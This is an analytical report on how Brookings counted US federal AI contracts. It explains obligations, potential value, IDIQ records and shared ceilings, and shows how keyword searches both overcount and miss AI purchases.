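# The Brookings analysis of federal AI spending in 2026

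## The Brookings report and how federal contracts record money

US federal agencies buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Since 2022 a small group of management scholars has used the purchase contracts to work out how much AI the government buys, which agencies buy it and which firms sell it. The Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, has published the results in three reports. The latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), came out on 18 May 2026.

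The Brookings report counts 1,743 AI contracts at 28 agencies, with effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion under those contracts, more than ten times the figure in the 2024 report. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, which is the most they could be worth if agencies took up every option and placed every order. Contracts at the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) accounted for $90.7 billion of that.

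Denford and colleagues also compared the contracts with "America's AI Action Plan", which the Trump administration issued in July 2025. They thought the contracts strongly supported the plan's aim of speeding up innovation, but they could conclude little from them about its other two aims, building AI infrastructure and leading in international diplomacy.

James Denford is a professor of management at the Royal Military College of Canada, and Gregory Dawson is a clinical professor at Arizona State University's business school. They and Kevin Desouza also wrote the 2024 report, with the researcher Jacob Larson. Leadership Connect, a firm with a large repository of federal contracts, supplied the data for the whole series. The authors searched for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description.

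Brookings discloses that Amazon gives it general, unrestricted donations, and says that no donation influenced the findings. Amazon has an interest in the subject because it sells cloud computing to federal agencies, but a general gift to a large institution is a weak reason to doubt a count of contracts. The 2024 report has a similar notice about the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies whose AI contracts the authors counted.

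The series began in 2022 with Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*. Its authors had previously compared countries' published AI strategies, and they now wanted to "follow the money" by examining what AI hardware, software and services the government was buying, and from whom. They had 663 contracts from about five years. Most were for professional, scientific and technical services, a category in which 245 of the 307 vendors had a single contract. The authors concluded that the market was young and fragmented and that the government was still experimenting. They thought it sensible to spread small investments widely, but they also called the market chaotic and feared that the United States would fall further behind China, whose national plan they expected to put large sums into a few promising projects. They wanted a stronger National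 Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, the body responsible for coordinating AI work across agencies.

Two years later, in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) looked at what had changed. Their main conclusion was that the government had begun to move from experimenting with AI to using it. They based this mostly on a surge of contracts with high maximum values, nearly all of them at the Defense Department. In this report they also began to separate money obligated, which they took as a sign of current investment, from potential value, which they took as a sign of "future appetite". In 2026 they described the government as "still in the experimental phase of AI", which fits poorly with their 2024 conclusion.

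Whether any of these conclusions hold depends a good deal on what officials write down when an agency buys something.

### One purchase, from Congress to payment

Consider an invented example. A small federal agency, the Coastal Survey, wants software that can spot damaged sea walls in aerial photographs.

The agency needs money from Congress before it can buy anything. Congress provides this through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend up to some amount on some purpose, usually within a set period. Suppose Congress appropriates $20 million for all of the agency's survey work in the coming federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. That law contains nothing about AI, so someone who read only the appropriation would not know that the agency planned to buy image-recognition software. This is a large part of the reason for counting contracts.

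*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides a purchase into three phases. Before the award, the agency works out what it needs and asks for offers. In the award phase, it compares the offers, negotiates and picks a vendor. After the award, it oversees the work and closes the contract. A contracting officer, an official with the authority to sign for the government, handles the award.

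The Coastal Survey does not know how many photographs it will need to process over the next five years, so its officer signs an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract with an invented firm, Tidewater. This kind of contract sets the terms now, and the agency buys later through separate orders. The contract guarantees Tidewater at least $100,000 in orders and limits total orders to $40 million, which is called the ceiling. The agency has no duty to buy anything beyond the guaranteed $100,000.

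On the day of signing, the officer places a first order for a $100,000 trial. This order creates an obligation, which is a binding commitment by the government to pay, now or later. Unless another law allows it, officials may not make such a commitment before Congress appropriates the money or for more than the account holds. So funds are set aside for the $100,000 obligation, but not for the rest of the $40 million.

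The trial goes well, and the agency places a second order for a year's work at $2 million, with two options that each let it buy a further year for another $2 million. The agency can let either option lapse. The order is also firm-fixed-price, so Tidewater gets $2 million for the year whether the work costs it $1.5 million or $2.5 million. GAO explains that agencies can use such prices when they know fairly definitely what they want. When they don't, they may agree to reimburse the vendor's costs instead.

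At first, the agency has only $1.5 million available for the second order. It adds the other $500,000 some months later, which officials call incremental funding. A year later, it exercises the first option and obligates another $2 million from that year's appropriation. It then drops one stretch of coast from the survey, agrees on a lower price with Tidewater, and cancels $100,000 of its commitment, which is called a deobligation.

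Meanwhile, Tidewater sends invoices, and each payment the government makes on them is an outlay. Outlays come after obligations, sometimes by years, because vendors usually do the work before they are paid.

| Event | Obligated to date | Paid to date | Contract's potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency signs the contract and orders the trial | $0.1 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Agency places the second order with part of the money | $1.6 million | $0.1 million | $40 million |
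| Agency adds the rest of the first year's money | $2.1 million | $1.0 million | $40 million |
| Agency takes up the first option | $4.1 million | $2.1 million | $40 million |
| Agency drops one stretch of coast | $4.0 million | $3.0 million | $40 million |

By the last row, someone could truthfully call this a $3 million, $4 million or $40 million AI contract. The Brookings papers report the equivalents of the $4 million and the $40 million. They give no figure for outlays, so although their titles refer to "spending", none of their totals measures money that agencies have paid out. Analysts often use obligations to measure contract spending, and the government has required all agencies to report outlays on individual awards only since fiscal year 2022, according to the *Federal Spending Guide* (2023).

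### How officials record the purchase

Contracting officers report each award, order and change to the Federal Procurement Data System, a database overseen by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. In the Tidewater case, the officer creates one record for the IDIQ contract and another for each of the two orders.

An IDIQ contract's total value and its obligations can end up on different records. According to GSA's *FPDS User's Manual* (2022), the guide for people who enter the data, an officer who records an IDIQ contract must fill in its total value but may leave the obligation blank. The Tidewater contract's own record would therefore show $40 million of potential value and no obligations. The $4 million in obligations would be recorded on the orders, which have a combined potential value of $6 million if the agency also uses the remaining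 option.

The totals an analyst reports depend on which records they find. An analyst who found only the main contract would report $40 million in potential value and nothing obligated, while one who found only the orders would report $6 million in potential value and $4 million obligated. Adding all three records together would give $46 million in potential value, although the agency can order no more than $40 million under the contract. This one purchase could also be counted as one, two or three contracts.

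Potential value is also not entirely uniform across contracts, though the rule for ordinary ones is clear. OMB and Treasury's *Amount of Award, Federal Action Obligation, Non-Federal Funding Amount* (2015), which set common definitions for federal spending data, defines it as the total the government could obligate if it used the base contract and all the options. GSA gives the example of a $10,000 contract with four option years at $12,500 each. The officer enters an obligation of $10,000 and a total value of $60,000, so the contract starts with a potential value six times the amount obligated.

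For an IDIQ contract, though, the officer is supposed to enter an estimate of all the orders the agency expects to place, which may be lower than the ceiling. If the Coastal Survey expected to order about $15 million of work, its officer could reasonably enter $15 million, while a more cautious officer in another agency might enter the full $40 million for an identical contract. (The table above assumes the full ceiling.) A sum of potential values across agencies therefore probably mixes forecasts with legal maximums, and the total alone doesn't show how much of each it includes.

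A ceiling can also be counted more than once when several vendors share it. Under federal rules, as GAO notes, contracting officers should prefer IDIQ contracts with more than one vendor where practicable, and the vendors then typically compete for orders. If the Coastal Survey had signed up five firms under a single $40 million ceiling and its officer had entered $40 million on each firm's record, the records would add up to $200 million.

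Agencies can also set up a blanket purchase agreement for things they buy repeatedly. As with an IDIQ contract, the agency and the vendor settle terms and prices in advance and the agency buys later. But GAO points out that a blanket purchase agreement is not a contract. The agency typically commits money only when it places an order. The procurement database nonetheless groups these agreements with IDIQ contracts as "indefinite delivery vehicles", and officers give both kinds a total estimated value. A large figure listed for a blanket purchase agreement therefore does not show that the agency has promised to spend that amount.

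Officers also give each contract a NAICS code, a six-digit number from the North American Industry Classification System that identifies the industry the work falls under. The first two digits give the broad sector. The most important sectors in the Brookings reports are 54, for professional, scientific and technical services, and 51, for information, which includes software publishing. Choosing between them can be hard. If Tidewater wrote its software specially for the Coastal Survey, the contract would probably go under 54, but if it sold the agency a licence for an existing product, 51 would fit better. The database does not check whether the code suits the purchase. GSA warns officers that the code for soybean farming passes every automatic check, whatever the agency is buying.

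### Where the records are public

Most people who want these records get them from USAspending, a free public website that draws its contract data from the procurement database. GSA also had its own search page, but it closed that page and moved the search to SAM.gov, another government site, where users need an account (*FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026*, 2026). GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* lists NASA's awards as an exception and directs users elsewhere for them. NASA had the third-highest number of contracts in the 2026 report, so this makes the Brookings figures slightly harder to check.

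The public records cover only unclassified contract actions above the "micro-purchase" threshold, which was generally $10,000 in 2022. Omitting smaller purchases hardly affects a total in the billions, but the lack of classified contracts matters more because the Defense Department dominates the Brookings figures. The department presumably does some of its AI work in secret, and nobody outside the government can say how much.

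Defense Department contracts also appear late. According to *About the Data* (2025), USAspending's guide to its sources, most contracts appear within five days of signing, but the department's appear after 90 days. The Brookings report does not name the database behind Leadership Connect's repository. If it was USAspending, the report cannot include defense contracts signed after about 17 February 2026, even though its period runs into March. The missing weeks would be a small part of the two and a half years covered, so they probably don't change the overall picture unless the department signed a very large contract in them.

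The last relevant part of the record is the description field, where the officer is supposed to enter a short, plain-English summary of what the agency is buying. *About the Data* acknowledges that agencies have persistently struggled with this: some descriptions are too long or too technical, some consist of administrative codes, and some contain no useful information. Tidewater's contract might read "AI-enabled inspection of coastal structures" or "image analysis software, sea walls", depending on who filled in the form. The software, the price and the ceiling would be the same either way, but a search for "AI" would find only the first description.

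## What counts as an AI contract

All three Brookings reports count a contract as an AI contract if its description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and they mention no further test. The contract's whole value counts, even if AI is a small part of the work.

The rule is easy to apply and needs no judgement about what AI is. Anyone with the same records and search settings should get the same list. But Denford and colleagues don't give the settings, such as whether the search covered only the description field or would match "A.I." with full stops. It presumably looked for "AI" as a separate word. A search for those two letters anywhere would also match "aircraft", "training", "repair" and "maintenance", and the government signs far more than 1,743 contracts for such things.

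Search settings can greatly change which contracts are counted. *Contract Award Data*, a help page for the government's own search site, lists options to match any of the words entered, all of them, or the exact phrase. A search for "artificial intelligence" set to "any" would also return contracts for military intelligence and artificial limbs. Readers can't check whether Leadership Connect made this mistake, though nothing suggests that it did.

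### Vendors with "AI" in their names

The vendor counts in the 2022 report are a strong hint that the search picked up contracts that had nothing to do with AI. According to Brookings, only one vendor, AI Solutions, had more than ten contracts, with 56 at NASA and 10 at the Defense Department. Only two others, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences, had more than five. All three have "AI" in their names, but artificial intelligence doesn't appear to be the main business of any of them.

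AI Solutions is the registered name of an aerospace engineering firm in Lanham, Maryland, which calls itself "a.i. solutions". The firm traces its history to a NASA contract for automating the planning of satellite manoeuvres. It now has more than 580 staff, who work on space missions, launches and missile defense. It also sells FreeFlyer, a program for designing and analysing spacecraft orbits, which it introduced in 1997. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, has a profile of the firm titled *AI Solutions*. The profile includes the firm's pitch to agencies, which covers flight dynamics, ground systems and launch engineering but does not mention artificial intelligence. "Ai" appears in the profile's keywords only as part of the firm's name.

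NASA's purchases from the firm fit this description. In July 2021 the agency renewed 64 maintenance agreements for FreeFlyer licences at its Goddard Space Flight Center for $250,536, according to SAM Daily's *FY21 Renewal Standalone for FreeFlyer Software Licenses* (2021), a reprint of the official notice. A much larger contract, ELVIS 3, had a potential value of $387.6 million. It began in 2017 and supports the NASA office that launches payloads on commercial rockets. According to NASA, the work includes mission analysis, safety engineering, communications and the upkeep of buildings at Vandenberg in California.

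The name of AI Signal Research, a firm in Huntsville, Alabama, is a poor guide to what agencies buy from it. The firm began in the early 1990s by analysing vibrations in the Space Shuttle's main engines. It has since added testing, engineering, training, logistics and "human capital", among other things, according to Huntsville/Madison County Chamber's *AI Signal Research, Inc*. SAM Daily (2017) carries an Army notice about extending the firm's contract to help test components at the Redstone Test Center in Alabama. SpaceNews reported that NASA had chosen the firm to support the part of its Marshall Space Flight Center that handled human resources, media relations and public exhibits, in a contract worth up to $39 million. NASA made that award in February 2002, according to SAM Daily's *Customer and Employee Relations Directorate Support Services* (2002), so it is too old to be in the Brookings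 data.

AI Biosciences, in College Station, Texas, makes diagnostic devices and sample preparation tools, according to HigherGov's *AI Biosciences*. One of its NASA awards, for $166,499 in 2022, funded a handheld squeegee that collects samples from surfaces in microgravity. Inknowvation's *A Microgravity-Compatible Handheld Squeegee-Aspirator Surface Sampler (SASS)* describes the project.

These firms made up a large part of the early data. Larson and colleagues later attributed 69 of the 472 contracts in the first batch, or about 15%, to AI Solutions, and named AI Signal Research as the top vendor by potential value. Only one vendor in that batch had more than $50 million, presumably AI Signal Research, which would give it at least 14% of the batch's $355 million. NASA's figures look the weakest. The agency had about 80 of the 474 contracts for professional, scientific and technical services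 in the 2022 report. If AI Solutions' 56 are among them, the firm accounts for about 70% of NASA's supposed AI contracts in that category.

These firms may also have partly shaped some of the 2022 report's conclusions. The report noted that many AI vendors were located near their federal clients and suggested that prior relationships may have played a role. But Lanham is a few miles from NASA's Goddard center, and Huntsville is home to NASA's Marshall center and the Army's Redstone Arsenal, so the pattern may partly reflect the space industry.

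### How the names could have got in

The search appears to have matched company names. This is an inference, because the authors don't publish their list of contracts, but it is a strong one. The three most frequent vendors all have "AI" in their names, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the search had found only real AI purchases.

The search may have covered the vendor's name as well as the description, or officers may have typed the vendor's name into the description. SledAI's *AI Solutions Inc*, a page on another site that republishes contract data, shows a dozen of the firm's orders from fiscal year 2024. One description, "A.I. SOLUTIONS FREEFLYER MAINTENANCE", includes the firm's name. The others, such as "FREEFLYER RENEWAL", mention neither the firm nor artificial intelligence.

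The evidence on which of these happened is mixed. ELVIS 3 suggests that the search didn't cover vendor names. A search that did should have found this contract, whose description in HigherGov is just the name of the launch-support programme, but the largest contract in the 2022 report was worth $192 million, about half of ELVIS 3's potential value. ELVIS 3 could still be among the 159 contracts for which no dollar value was available. The matches for AI Biosciences suggest that the search did include vendors. The firm's NASA awards tend to have technical titles that leave out its name, so it is hard to see how it could otherwise have more than five matches.

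Some of the matches may also be correct. In March 2026, a.i. solutions (2026) announced a research partnership with the US Geological Survey to use AI in operating the Landsat satellites, which photograph the Earth. This is a cooperative research agreement, and it came years after the first batch, so it is weak evidence that the 69 contracts involved AI. Still, a firm's name alone is not enough reason to count or exclude its contracts.

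### Whether the 2026 figures have the same fault

The problem seems to have shrunk by 2024. In the second batch, no vendor had more than four contracts. AI Solutions had averaged about 13 a year in the first batch, so it should have had at least a dozen in the second if nothing had changed. The firm was still selling to NASA. HigherGov lists a FreeFlyer renewal in June 2022, and there were several more in 2024. Someone probably changed the search or removed the firm's contracts, although Larson and colleagues don't mention either. If so, the batches are less comparable than the unchanged rule suggests.

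The same firms were still winning work in the period covered by the 2026 batch. In August 2024, NASA ordered a module from AI Biosciences that prepares samples without hazardous chemicals, according to HigherGov. In February 2026, the military ordered satellite operations worth up to $4.3 million from AI Solutions, and the description on HigherGov does not mention AI. A search of descriptions alone would correctly leave out both orders, while one that included vendors' names would count them. Either search could count the June 2024 order described as "A.I. SOLUTIONS FREEFLYER MAINTENANCE" if it ignored full stops, but that order was worth only $22,000.

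Errors at NASA would barely affect the overall totals. The 2026 report includes 71 NASA contracts with a combined potential value of $45 million. Even removing all of them would cut the total number of contracts by only 4% and the total potential value by 0.05%. The errors would matter to anyone who wanted to know how much AI NASA buys.

A name match at the Defense Department could cause a larger error. In January 2026, a.i. solutions (2026) announced that it had won a place on SHIELD, a multi-vendor missile-defense IDIQ contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. That is more than the Brookings total of $91.8 billion, so the total can't include the full ceiling, under this firm's name or any other. Washington Technology's *Army finalizes $910M test, engineering award* (2024) describes another large award in the period, a five-year contract at Redstone for a joint venture between AI Signal Research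 and a larger company, Astrion. The venture is called Joint Technical Solutions, so a search for "AI" would probably miss it. If the contract were counted, it would make up about 1% of the total.

Company names probably account for very little of the $91.8 billion. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a blog post by Dawson, Denford and Desouza for IBM about the same data, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the largest vendors by value. None of these five has "AI" as a separate word in its name.

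A bigger concern for the 2026 total is contracts that mention AI only in passing. OpenGrants lists a $599,989 contract from the National Institutes of Health for a treatment that uses RNA to deliver antibodies against hepatitis B. The vendor plans to use AI to optimise the RNA sequence. If the contract's official description has the same wording, the rule counts all $599,989 as AI spending, although the agency is mainly paying for drug research. A contract of this size barely changes the total, but a multibillion-dollar defense contract for computer services that listed AI among twenty other tasks would also count in full. Readers can't tell from the Brookings report how many contracts are like that.

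### AI purchases that the search would miss

In December 2025 the Army placed a $68.9 million order with Palantir, a software company that is among the largest AI vendors in the 2026 report. HigherGov (2025) gives the order's description as "Army Vantage Data Analytics Platform", so a search for "AI" would not find it.

People could reasonably disagree about whether Vantage is an AI purchase, since a data platform can include AI tools without being mainly AI. Under the keyword rule, the answer depends on how one officer worded the description. The Army placed this order under a larger indefinite-delivery contract. If the description of that parent contract mentions AI, the search would include the parent's potential value and miss the $68.9 million obligated on the order, much as in the Tidewater example.

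The best evidence on how agencies buy AI comes from GAO's review of April 2026. Its auditors began with AI systems and then looked for the contracts behind them, the reverse of the Brookings analysis. For civilian agencies, they found uses of AI in the agencies' public inventories and in news reports, then asked officials which uses had a contract. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so the auditors went through a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities with the department's officials.

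GAO's auditors chose 13 acquisitions to study: four each from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three from the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two from GSA. These acquisitions involved 44 contracts and agreements, signed between September 2018 and February 2025. That averages more than three per acquisition, so the number of contracts is not a count of AI systems. The auditors picked the 13 for variety, and GAO warns that the results do not generalise. The cases show how the Brookings search can miss an AI purchase, but they can't be used to estimate the share it misses.

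One of GSA's two cases is a chatbot that helps staff with questions about buildings. GSA was buying software to track the maintenance of facilities and equipment, and officials told the auditors that the vendor offered the chatbot as an extra GSA had not requested. An officer buying maintenance software has little reason to write "AI" in the description, and may write the description before the vendor adds a chatbot. The Department of Veterans Affairs acquired some of its AI in a similar way. It ordered medical software called Persyst from GSA's catalogue of approved vendors, and the software included deep learning, a form of AI, to detect seizures.

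The Air Force told the auditors that it had instead used a partnership intermediary agreement for NIPRGPT, its chatbot similar to ChatGPT. In such an agreement, a non-profit connects the government with companies and universities. Under its agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute, the Air Force ordered expert help with assessing technology and analysing problems. A record of that order might well describe the expert help without mentioning the chatbot.

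Maven, which analyses aerial and satellite imagery to find potential military targets for people to assess, is one of the government's best-known AI programmes. But officials reported that its early contracts lacked AI-related requirements because the Defense Department wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials have written more precise terms into later contracts. A keyword search might therefore find the later contracts more easily than the early ones, and show growth when only the wording had changed.

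GAO also found that agencies often buy AI as a service, in which the vendor runs the system and supplies the results. The description of a service contract may name the task, such as assessing storm damage, without mentioning AI. A search can also miss AI that is part of a larger machine. The Army wants AI to improve targeting on its planned XM-30 combat vehicles, but it rejected vendors' proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in all. If it had accepted a deal that included the AI in the price of the vehicles, the contract would probably have been recorded as a vehicle purchase, and the search could have missed hundreds of millions of dollars of AI.

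### Other transaction agreements and secret work

Some agencies can also buy AI without an ordinary contract. Congress allows the Defense Department and certain other agencies to sign "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal procurement rules. The Defense Department can use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production based on those prototypes. The parties can negotiate terms that the standard rules would fix, including who owns the intellectual property and how the vendor keeps its accounts. This flexibility appeals to technology companies that don't usually sell to the government. GAO has warned that the agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

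Other transaction agreements matter for counting AI contracts because the Defense Department has used them with the companies that build the most advanced models. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. Denford and colleagues write only of "federal contracts" and don't say whether Leadership Connect's data include other transaction agreements. If these four are missing, the report leaves out up to $800 million in potential value. The omission would be less than 1% of the report's total, but a serious gap in any account of which firms supply the government's AI.

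The public contract records also leave out classified work. The Defense Department's classified list of over 200 activities doesn't measure that work, because a classified list can include public projects such as Maven. But the list does give the department an overview of its AI work that outsiders can't compare with the Brookings figures.

### Other ways to find AI contracts

The simplest improvement would be to search for more terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", or to search more text. GovSpend's *New Federal Contracts Search* describes a commercial tool that looks for keywords in contract titles and in the documents agencies publish when they ask for offers. Searching those documents would help find AI contracts with short or cryptic descriptions. It would also bring in more contracts that mention AI only in passing, because the documents can be long and a single reference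 would be enough for a match.

Another approach is to have people read the records. Analysts at GovWin, a market research service, review federal contract spending on several technologies each year, and published their AI estimate in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025). Someone who knows the market would exclude FreeFlyer renewals at once and would probably recognise Vantage. But different experts would count different contracts as AI, and an outsider can't easily reproduce their choices.

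A reader could find contracts that were wrongly included by reading all 1,743 descriptions in the 2026 batch, which would take about 29 hours at a minute each. Finding those that were wrongly left out is much harder, because it means going through all the contracts that the search did not return.

A text classifier could do that. It learns from examples labelled by experts, then estimates how likely each new record is to concern AI. It could use the vendor, industry code and description together, so it might classify "image analysis software" as AI even though neither keyword appears. Someone would still have to choose a cut-off. A low one would keep borderline cases like Vantage but also let in a lot of ordinary data analysis. The classifier would also be limited to the information in the record, as a human reader would be.

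| Purchase | Search of descriptions | Search of descriptions and vendors' names | Expert who reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FREEFLYER RENEWAL", from AI Solutions | Leaves out | Counts | Leaves out |
| "A.I. SOLUTIONS FREEFLYER MAINTENANCE" | Counts, if it ignores full stops | Counts | Leaves out |
| Hepatitis B treatment designed with some help from AI | Counts in full, if the description mentions AI | Counts in full, if the description mentions AI | Might count a part |
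| "Army Vantage Data Analytics Platform" | Leaves out | Leaves out | Probably counts |
| Maintenance software with a chatbot added by the vendor | Probably leaves out | Probably leaves out | Probably leaves out |

Researchers can also study federal AI use without relying on contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a separate study from the spending series, draws on agencies' inventories of their AI uses, along with employment records and interviews. An inventory can include the GSA chatbot and tools that an agency's own staff built, but it lists uses, so it can't replace a count of dollars. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, note that auditors have found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate, and that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from them. These gaps severely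 limit the inventories' usefulness for checking the Brookings spending figures.

Budget documents do cover the department, at least in part. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank, used agencies' budget requests to estimate federal funding for AI research and development. It complained that the government does not report this money in a standardised, timely and accurate way, and that late and irregular budgets make individual programmes especially hard to follow. Analysts who start from budgets therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as AI, as do those who start from contracts.

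## Money obligated and money that may be spent

According to the Brookings report, agencies had committed to pay $7.2 billion by the time of the count and could end up paying as much as $91.8 billion. They may or may not spend the remaining $84.6 billion.

Obligations and potential value are easy to confuse. Obligations in the 2024 batch were $675 million, but *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a follow-up Brookings article that uses the same data, says obligations grew from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The $355 million was the potential value of the 2022 batch.

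Dividing obligations by potential value gives the share that agencies had committed to pay in each batch.

| Batch | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.56 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The 2022 share is the least certain. INDIAai's *U.S. government's AI expenditure at a nascent stage*, a summary of the 2022 report, gives over $1 billion for professional, scientific and technical services alone. Larson and colleagues later put the potential value of that category at $311 million, for what should be roughly the same contracts. If the higher figure was right and obligations were still $261 million, the 2022 share would be about a quarter at most, and the later fall would be much smaller.

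### Why the share fell

Obligations rose with each batch, so the fall does not mean that agencies spent less. The 8% is a share of a ceiling, which is only a limit, so it does not measure progress through a spending plan.

The fall is probably mainly because more of the potential value is now in parent contracts, which set terms for later orders. Denford and colleagues report that "order-dependent" contracts, which leave the price to each order, hold most of the potential value in the 2026 batch. In procurement records, this label applies only to indefinite-delivery contracts and similar agreements.

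The Defense Department's instructions to its contracting officers, *PGI 204.606 Reporting data*, say that the department does not obligate funds on indefinite-delivery contracts themselves. As in the Tidewater example, the money appears only on the orders, so a defense parent contract's own record shows $0 even after the vendor has done $1 billion of work. Defense contracts hold 98.9% of the potential value in the 2026 report, so the 8% may largely come from comparing the ceilings on one set of records with the money on another.

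Figures for the earlier batches fit this explanation. TIME, reporting on the 2024 study, put the Defense Department's obligations at $190 million in the first batch and $557 million in the second. As a share of the potential value of the department's contracts, obligations fell from 71% to 13%. For all other agencies combined, the share fell from 83% to 50%. Defense therefore accounted for most of the drop, although something was also lowering the share elsewhere.

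The age of the contracts may explain part of the drop. Agencies obligate money over several years, and the first batch went back to October 2016, so many of its contracts were mostly complete. The second batch covered less than two years. But the third covered about two and a half, so age doesn't explain the further drop to 8% unless most of the value came from contracts signed near the end of that period.

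### The 251 contracts with no money obligated

Larson and colleagues traced the jump in potential value in 2024 to two groups of contracts. The first has 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each, or $3.39 billion in total, and the second has 25 with a maximum of $30 million each, or $750 million in total. None of these contracts had any money obligated, yet together they make up $4.14 billion, or 91% of the report's total potential value.

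The Brookings analysis suggested that officials had set up these contracts at the highest value they had authority to sign, with funding to follow. The contracts were its main evidence for a shift from experimenting with AI to using it, although the data showed no purchases under them. The remark that none had funds "yet" may also be misleading. If these were parent contracts, the money would never appear on their own records, however many orders the department placed.

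The figures in the 2024 report are also inconsistent. Subtracting $4.14 billion from the total potential value of $4.56 billion leaves $421 million for all the other contracts, but the report lists $675 million obligated on them. Agencies can't normally obligate more than a contract's potential value.

Some of the report's figures may be running totals. It lists 657 Defense Department contracts, more than the 489 in the whole second batch, so that number must include the first batch. If the $675 million also includes the first batch's $261 million, new obligations were $414 million, which just fits the other figures, and the obligated share of the new contracts would be about 10% instead of 15%. But if the $4.56 billion is a running total too, only $66 million of potential value is left for the other new contracts, and the discrepancy returns.

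Many of the 226 contracts were probably agreements that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) arranged in early 2022. JAIC was the Defense Department's office for spreading AI through the armed forces, later merged into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. JAIC announced that an Army contracting office had signed blanket purchase agreements, each worth up to $15 million, with 79 vendors for testing AI systems. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* lists the same ceiling and no money obligated.

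A second set of agreements, to prepare data for AI, followed in March 2022. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) AI Data Readiness* again shows $15 million and no obligations. These agreements have a NAICS code in sector 51, where Larson and colleagues found $2.195 billion of new potential value. Agencies had obligated $17 million on other contracts in that sector, so those contracts must account for at least that much of the total. The rest would cover about 145 agreements at $15 million each. With the 79 testing agreements, that makes 224, two fewer than the 226 in the report.

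This would be quite a coincidence if the agreements weren't in the data. But their inclusion is still an inference, and it depends on a guess about how many firms hold data-readiness agreements. The dates also conflict, because the 2024 report puts its new contracts after August 2022, while the 2026 report dates the same batch from January 2022, which would include both sets. A search for "AI" as a separate word would also miss at least one data-readiness agreement, whose official description is just "Jaic Draid BOA".

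### One ceiling recorded many times

If the inference is right, most of the potential value in the 2024 report came from counting two shared limits repeatedly. CDAO's *T&E BPA Ordering Guide* gives a maximum of $249.5 million for the testing agreements. Edwards (2021), in *DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP*, reports that figure for the whole programme when JAIC first asked for offers. But 79 agreements at $15 million each come to $1.185 billion, nearly five times that maximum.

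The data-readiness programme has a maximum of $241.6 million, according to CDAO's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) Services Basic Ordering Agreement* (2025). Striveworks, one of the vendors, describes this as a limit "across its recipients" in *MLOps Leader Eligible to Participate in the Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). About 145 agreements at $15 million each would come to $2.175 billion, nine times the limit.

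Together, the two sets would have added $3.36 billion to the 2024 total, although agencies could order at most $491 million under them. Counting each limit once would cut the report's potential value from $4.56 billion to about $1.7 billion and raise the obligated share from 15% to about 40%.

Vendors' announcements can make the same ceiling look even larger. Defense News' *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal* (2022) reports a statement by MORSE Corp, one of the data-readiness vendors, that the contract was worth up to $241 million. MORSE was among the ten largest vendors in the 2024 report, but the report can't have listed that amount for it, because only the top vendor, Palantir, had more than $100 million.

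Some official records now match the announcements. HigherGov lists a ceiling of $249 million for one vendor's testing agreement, of which agencies have used 0%. If officers entered that figure for all 79 vendors, the records would add up to $19.7 billion, more than a fifth of the 2026 report's total, for a programme limited to $249.5 million. The agreements began in 2022, so they shouldn't be in the 2026 batch. But Denford and colleagues don't say how they treated shared ceilings, and a newer programme with ceilings recorded the same way could easily add billions.

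The Defense Department's reporting rules only partly prevent this. When a programme has several vendors, each indefinite-delivery contract is supposed to show its own maximum, which the instructions warn may differ from the programme's ceiling. These maximums can be added together if the officer splits the ceiling among the vendors. But if any one vendor could win all the work, each contract's maximum is the full ceiling, and the records can't be added together even when the officer follows the rule exactly. For purchase agreements, officers are supposed to enter the orders they expect. Entries of $15 million for each of 79 vendors can't be expected orders, because they total $1.185 billion and the vendors were sharing $249.5 million.

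Other defense contracts also have shared ceilings. An Army research contract published by Deloitte limits its holders "collectively" to $900 million. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's list of active contracts (AFRL 2025), ceilings on multi-vendor contracts are marked as shared in a column heading. The list shows three suppliers of hotel rooms at $8.5 million each, and a reader who missed the heading would count $25.5 million instead of $8.5 million.

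The Missile Defense Agency's SHIELD contract is an extreme case. Its $151 billion ceiling is larger than the entire Brookings total, so the total can't include it in full. The contract has many holders, including a.i. solutions, and just two records showing the full ceiling would add up to $302 billion, more than three times the Brookings total. That total probably excludes SHIELD entirely, because the contract's name (Scalable Homeland Innovative Enterprise Layered Defense) doesn't mention AI.

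### Parent contracts and their orders

Adding a parent contract's value to the values of its orders can count the same money twice, as the Tidewater records showed. Under FPDS's *Create a Delivery/Task Order Against an IDV (DO/TO)*, officers also enter a total value for each order, including its options.

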